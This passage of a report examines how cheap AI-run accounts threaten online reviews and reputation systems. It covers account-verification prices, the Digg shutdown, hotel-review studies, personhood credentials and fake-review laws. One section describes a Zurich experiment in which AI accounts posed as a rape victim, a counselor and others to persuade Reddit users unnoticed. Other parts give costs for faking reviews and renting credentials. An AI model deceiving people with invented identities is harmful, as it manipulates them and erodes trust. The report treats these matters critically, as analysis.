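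High prices in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to SIM costs and photo ID rules, offer less protection than they seem to. An attacker can open a Facebook account with a Russian number and comment on American elections, and most readers won't notice. A local number is more useful on Telegram and WhatsApp, where phone numbers are visible. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. This suggests that political campaigns were buying local accounts, though prices alone are not enough to identify the buyers.

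Crude fake comments were already cheap before chatbots became popular. A 2022 study found that 200 comments on a typical social media post cost about ten euros, or five cents each. AI can't save an attacker much on such comments. It could save much more on accounts that have to hold a conversation and earn other users' respect.

### AI personas on r/changemyview

Reddit's r/changemyview is a forum of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its writer a "delta". Users also collect karma, Reddit's general measure of reputation. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025.

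Their software randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. The first showed language models only the post. The second also gave them the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it was posted.

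Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17 percent of the time. With personal details, the rate was 18 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The specially trained model's rate was 9 percent, and the rate for ordinary users' direct replies was about 3 percent. The AI accounts gathered more than 10,000 karma, and the researchers say no user suggested that AI had written the comments.

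The writing would have cost very little. If each draft had 200 tokens, the 16 drafts for each comment would have cost about 3 cents at GPT-4o's August 2024 price, not counting instructions or the tournament. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments, so writing four months of well-received comments would have cost about $57.

The percentages make the comparison with people look clearer than it is. Of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, they left 583 out of the analysis because the posts were later deleted. The software also chose the best of 16 drafts, while many people presumably post their first. Still, the personalized replies did better than 99 percent of the forum's regular commenters, some of whom surely write their arguments with care.

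The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of invented experience. This is a serious flaw in a study of persuasion, but it matters less for reputation systems, since an attacker would use both.

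Reddit noticed more than its users did. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, 21 of which Reddit had removed, although the order of events is unclear. As with reviews, a platform has an advantage over readers because it can see how accounts behave, while readers see only the text.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and objected that nobody had asked them or their members. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. But tests on a copy could not have shown whether live users would give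 AI accounts karma, which is the most important result for this report.

Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argued that the study had harmed the forum because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The university considered the risks minimal but issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and Retraction Watch later learned that the team had not followed its ethics committee's recommendations. 404 Media reported that Reddit prepared legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

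### Digg's closure and the missing count

Digg, a once-popular site where users vote on news stories, relaunched with an open beta on January 14, 2026, and closed about two months later, according to TechSpot (2026). In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. AI agents and automated accounts then overwhelmed the site's defenses. Mezzell said a site loses its foundation when nobody can trust that its votes and comments are real.

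That confirms that Digg's management considered the site's votes unreliable. Bots may not have been the only reason the site closed, since Mezzell also blamed the difficulty of finding a product that enough people wanted, in a statement quoted by The Daily Dot. According to Perez's *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed*, Digg has since returned as an AI news aggregator that aims to find stories by tracking influential voices. In the terms of Cheng and Friedman's theorem, it no longer treats all participants alike.

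None of these cases shows how many accounts AI runs across the internet. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to hold automated conversations, but that is only one discovery. Their index also lists millions of phone checks for sale in the United States and Britain. Buyers could use these to open accounts, but they might run the accounts by hand. Lerman and colleagues say the popular "dead internet theory", which holds that automated systems already produce much of what is online, lacks rigorous evidence. Any count of detected bots will also miss the most convincing ones, such as the 13 Zurich accounts that Reddit removed only after the researchers disclosed them.

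## Verification, authentication and the cost of lying

Digg closed partly because its managers could no longer tell which votes came from people. In 2019, Russell had already suggested ways to protect reputation systems, and he added more in his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Researchers and lawmakers have since developed other protections, including credentials that prove an account holder is human.

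### Russell's two protections

On page 108, Russell proposes adding sources that are as close as possible to ground truth, meaning facts established independently of the reputation system. A single fact known for certain can discredit any number of sources that contradict it. His model is the notary, who in many countries vouches for legal and property records. Notaries usually have no stake in the transaction, and governments or professional societies license them. London's Worshipful Company of Scriveners has done this work since 1373. Russell suggests fact-checkers could adopt similar standards, qualifications and licenses.

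To outweigh many independent reviewers, a single source has to be almost always right. Suppose a traveler thinks a hotel is as likely to have a pool as not. Twelve independent reviewers, each right 60 percent of the time, say it has one. Each review multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they make a pool about 130 times as likely as no pool. If an inspector who is right 99 percent of the time then reports no pool, the odds are divided by 99 and still slightly favor a pool. But if one person runs all twelve accounts, their reviews deserve no more weight than a single review, and the inspector's report makes a pool very unlikely. A nearly certain source is therefore much more useful when readers know how many separate people wrote the reviews. An inspector can't settle matters of opinion, though, such as whether the staff were friendly.

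The other protection is to make lying expensive. Some hotel sites accept reviews only from people who booked and paid for a room through the site. Russell writes on page 109 that their ratings are "far less biased" than those on sites open to anyone, because a fraudulent reviewer has to pay for a room they don't need.

He is more cautious about legal penalties, since "no one wants a Ministry of Truth". He notes that Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which requires platforms to remove certain hate speech and fake news, penalizes the platform rather than the person who posted the material. But many countries and US states forbid recording a phone call without permission, so he thinks it should at least be possible to penalize fictitious audio and video of real people. That penalty would not cover most bot armies, whose members don't imitate real people.

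Russell also relies on two motives. Almost nobody wants to be knowingly lied to, so people of all political views have a reason to use tools that separate truth from lies. Nobody, least of all a news outlet, wants to be known as a liar, so outlets have a reason to sign codes of conduct and accept outside fact-checking. Platforms could let users choose to see only sources that do so.

### The Senate testimony

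In July 2023, Stuart Russell told a Senate subcommittee that the country urgently needed enforceable standards for labeling content and recording where it came from (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*). He suggested watermarks for both original and machine-generated material. Many coalitions were already promoting such standards, but some of the standards conflicted, so he asked for national leadership.

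He returned to the idea behind the notaries, adding audit firms, county title registries and testing companies as examples. Property and stock markets also depend on honesty, and they rely on disinterested institutions with strict rules. For online information, he preferred that third parties rate sources and that platforms offer filters based on the ratings instead of deciding for themselves what to remove. This would take some power away from platforms, but readers would have to decide which raters to trust. The circularity he described in 2019 could return unless the raters checked sources against outside facts.

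Russell also called for an "absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. He was more tentative about identity, saying that better digital authentication "may" be necessary to prevent the impersonation of specific individuals. He did not propose limiting each person to one account, so personhood credentials are a later addition to his protections.

A right to know is hard to enforce against the people most likely to violate it. A company with an honest customer-service bot will label it, but the operator of a bot army has a strong incentive not to. Labels on text also wouldn't distinguish a fraudster from a hotel guest who had a chatbot tidy up a true complaint.

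### Four things a check can establish

Platforms often describe an account or review as "verified" without explaining what they checked. A check can establish that a person is behind the account, that this person has only one account, that the experience took place, or that the statement is true. The main remedies cover different parts of this list:

| Remedy | A person is behind the account | The person has only one account | The experience took place | The statement is true |
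|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers and inspectors | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, for facts they can check |
| Independent ratings of sources | No | No | No | Indirectly, from the source's record |
| Right to know about machines | Yes, if operators obey | No | No | No |
| Phone check | Not reliably | No | No | No |
| Paid booking or purchase | Not reliably | No | Confirms the payment, not the stay or use | No |
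| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrollment | Yes, for each issuer | No | No |

Legal penalties are not in the table because they do not check anything in advance. They discourage lying only if someone later discovers it.

### TripAdvisor and Expedia

For his claim about hotel sites, Russell cites *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014), which compared 2,931 American hotels on two websites in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months.

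The average hotel had 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. One- and two-star reviews made up 25 percent of its reviews on TripAdvisor and 15 percent on Expedia. The two sites may attract different customers, so these gaps do not measure fraud. Unverified reviews on Trustpilot were also about one star lower than verified ones, but many of the unverified reviews may have been honest complaints.

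Mayzlin and colleagues therefore looked at whether the gap between the sites was larger for hotels whose owners or neighbors had more reason to cheat. A hotel gains most from posting fake bad reviews of a nearby competitor. A small owner with an independent hotel also has less to lose from a scandal than a company with dozens of hotels. If fake reviews are easier to post on TripAdvisor, independent hotels with small owners should have unusually good ratings there, and their neighbors unusually bad ones.

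The results mostly fit that prediction. Relative to Expedia, the share of TripAdvisor reviews with one or two stars was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels with an independent neighbor within half a kilometer than for hotels with no neighbor that close. For the average hotel, which had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, that is about six extra negative reviews. The share of five-star reviews was 2.4 points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points higher for small owners than for large ones. Together, these two differences amount to about seven extra five-star reviews.

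Seven fake five-star reviews among 120 would raise an average of about 3.43 to 3.52, and six fake one-star reviews would lower an average of 3.65 by about 0.13 stars. Changes of this size could alter a rounded rating but would not make a bad hotel look like a good one. However, Mayzlin and colleagues could estimate only the difference in faking between types of hotel, not the amount common to all of them, so the total could be considerably larger.

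The evidence of attacks on neighbors is stronger than the evidence of self-promotion. If TripAdvisor users like small independent hotels more than Expedia users do, the extra praise may be honest. PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews* reports that TripAdvisor's Kevin Carter mentioned personalized service and value in his response to the study. The estimates for self-promotion also shrank by about half once the researchers accounted for features such as a hotel's age and class. But it is hard to see why TripAdvisor users would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door. A comparison with a third site, Orbitz, gave similar results, though some effects were smaller.

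The study therefore supports Russell's view that requiring a booking reduces bias, but "far less biased" overstates its results. Expedia's rule also had a disadvantage that Russell does not mention. The average hotel on Expedia had only 42 reviews, about a third as many as on TripAdvisor, so about a third as many fakes would shift a plain average by the same amount. The booking rule still helps as long as it more than triples the cost of each fake, which the price of a hotel room easily does.

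### When the seller gets the money back

A business can get around a purchase requirement for reviews by buying from itself. Suppose a room costs $120 and the booking site keeps a 20 percent commission. A hotel that books its own empty room loses only the $24 commission. To post a fake negative review of a rival, it would have to spend the full $120, most of which would go to the rival.

For a hotel with 100 genuine reviews, moving from 4.0 to 4.5 stars takes 100 fake five-star reviews, or $2,400 in commissions at these prices. Lowering a rival from 4.5 to 4.0 takes only 17 one-star reviews, but booking the rooms costs $2,040. The booking requirement therefore almost cancels the savings from needing fewer reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues also point out that a reviewer who pays by credit card is not anonymous to Expedia, which increases the risk of getting caught.

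Sellers can also pay recruits to buy a product and then praise it, a practice that INFORMS's *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales* describes on Amazon. Because the purchase is real, the review can pass every check except one for whether it is true.

Mayzlin and colleagues include a simple model of how much a higher cost would help. A firm that sells at price p chooses an amount e of fake praise. Let δ stand for the damage it expects if someone catches it, and t for how strongly customers prefer one firm over another for reasons other than quality. Each unit of fake praise brings in p/2t, while its extra cost rises with the amount already posted and equals δe. The firm stops when the two are equal:

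e = p/(2tδ)

Doubling δ halves the faking but never eliminates it. Customers in the model know that firms cheat and mark their ratings down accordingly, so on average the fakes do not mislead them. Firms still post fakes because an honest firm would suffer the same markdown without having inflated its rating. This result requires customers to know how much faking to expect. If AI suddenly makes faking cheaper, customers may keep marking ratings down by the old amount and be misled.

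The model also assumes that each additional fake costs more than the last, partly because it has to differ in style from the others. Language models now supply that variety cheaply, so deterrence has to depend much more on payment and the risk of exposure.

### Who fears being known as a liar

The same hotel data offer a test of Russell's claim about reputation. Archon Hospitality owned 41 hotels in the cities studied. A fake review would help only one of them, but a scandal could damage all 41. Mayzlin and colleagues found signs of less cheating among such large owners. They also report that after an executive at one of the hotels in Ireland's Lynch Hotel Group solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

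When Yelp suspects a business of manipulating reviews, it puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the business's page, usually for about 90 days. A George Mason University study of these alerts, reported in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), suggests that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose customers' trust.

This supports Russell's motive for businesses that platforms catch and publicly name, but it provides little evidence about those that escape notice. Yi Cao of George Mason told Scripps News that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners to find suspects. An alert may also make customers doubt honest reviews on the page. If a business can trigger an alert on a competitor's page by posting obviously fake praise there, it can use alerts to harm that competitor.

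People can abandon a fake identity after one lie, so shame deters them only when someone can trace a fake review to a business that intends to stay open.

### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential proves that an account holder is a real person and has no other credential from the same issuer, without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). The credentials rely on software being unable to turn up in person or forge sound cryptographic proofs.

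In one possible design, a woman shows her passport to an issuer, which checks that she has not enrolled before. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. When she joins a review site, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds the secret key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry or anything else.

Her phone also combines the secret key with the site's name to produce a code. The code is always the same on that site, so she cannot open a second account or return under a new name after a ban. Another site receives a different code, and the two sites cannot use the codes to link her accounts. These codes are close to Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms.

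The limit weakens if a site accepts several issuers. With ten issuers, one person could obtain ten credentials and open ten accounts, so two people could post the 17 one-star reviews in the earlier example. That is still much better than one person having thousands of accounts.

By late 2026, the best-known working system was World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Its Orb device scans a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. More than ten million people had enrolled by 2025, too few for a global review site to require World ID of every user. European Union law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These can support pseudonyms, but a wallet is a personhood credential only if it also limits its owner to one pseudonym per site.

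### Objections to the credentials

Members of an HIV support forum might worry about any system that starts by checking passports. Adler and colleagues answer that the issuer never learns where people use their credentials, and the forum never learns their names. That is a good answer if the software works as designed and sites do not also ask for names. But a permanent pseudonym links everything a person writes on one site, so a single careless remark could reveal who wrote years of posts.

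Some people have no passport or smartphone, and others will not let a company scan their eyes. Accepting several kinds of evidence would exclude fewer of them, but with more issuers, each person could open more accounts. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World from offering money for iris scans because the payment could influence people's consent.

Issuers would also have considerable power. A government could deny credentials to its critics, or issue a million to people who do not exist so that its bots could pass as human. Adler and colleagues favor several issuers so that no single one controls access. This would help people whom one issuer has refused, but it would not stop a dishonest issuer from inventing people. Issuers would need to be audited, and sites would need to be able to stop accepting credentials from any that failed.

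Finally, people can rent out their credentials. If the going rate were $20, a hundred accounts would cost $2,000, compared with about $12 for a hundred Amazon phone checks. Issuers can make renting harder by periodically requiring holders to reconfirm their identity. People also have a reason to refuse, because a holder whose account is banned loses access to that site. A determined buyer can still rent credentials, but would have to recruit real people to build a bot army.

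### Legal penalties in the United States and Britain

Governments fined businesses for fake reviews long before ChatGPT. Mayzlin and colleagues note that in 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York about fake reviews of itself. More recent laws address fake reviews directly.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024, with a maximum penalty of almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The rule covers AI-generated reviews by people who do not exist, and it forbids paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It does not make a website liable merely for hosting what its users post. In December 2025, the commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

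The maximum penalty would deter almost anyone who expected to pay it. The seller in Tadelis's example saves $5 by cheating a customer, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a $52,000 fine would outweigh the gain. But an anonymous seller abroad may face no realistic chance of being fined. UCLA Anderson Review cautions that regulation may not be enough to repair the market, particularly once shoppers are suspicious of ratings in general.

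Britain's ban on fake reviews, in force since April 2025, places more responsibility on platforms. Businesses may not write or commission fake reviews, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The British law covers both platforms and those who produce or buy the fakes, whereas Germany's law penalized only the platform and the American rule mainly targets producers and buyers. Including platforms makes sense because they can see patterns that customers can't.

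American authorities have been less consistent about the software. Rytr, an AI writing service, had a feature that turned a few words into a detailed review, often with specifics the user had not supplied. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of providing the means to deceive, and said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commission's final order that December barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

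Two of the five commissioners had dissented, partly because the tool also had honest uses. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman by December 2025, when the commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The reversal did not change the rule on fake reviews, so a business that uses such a tool to invent customers can still be fined.
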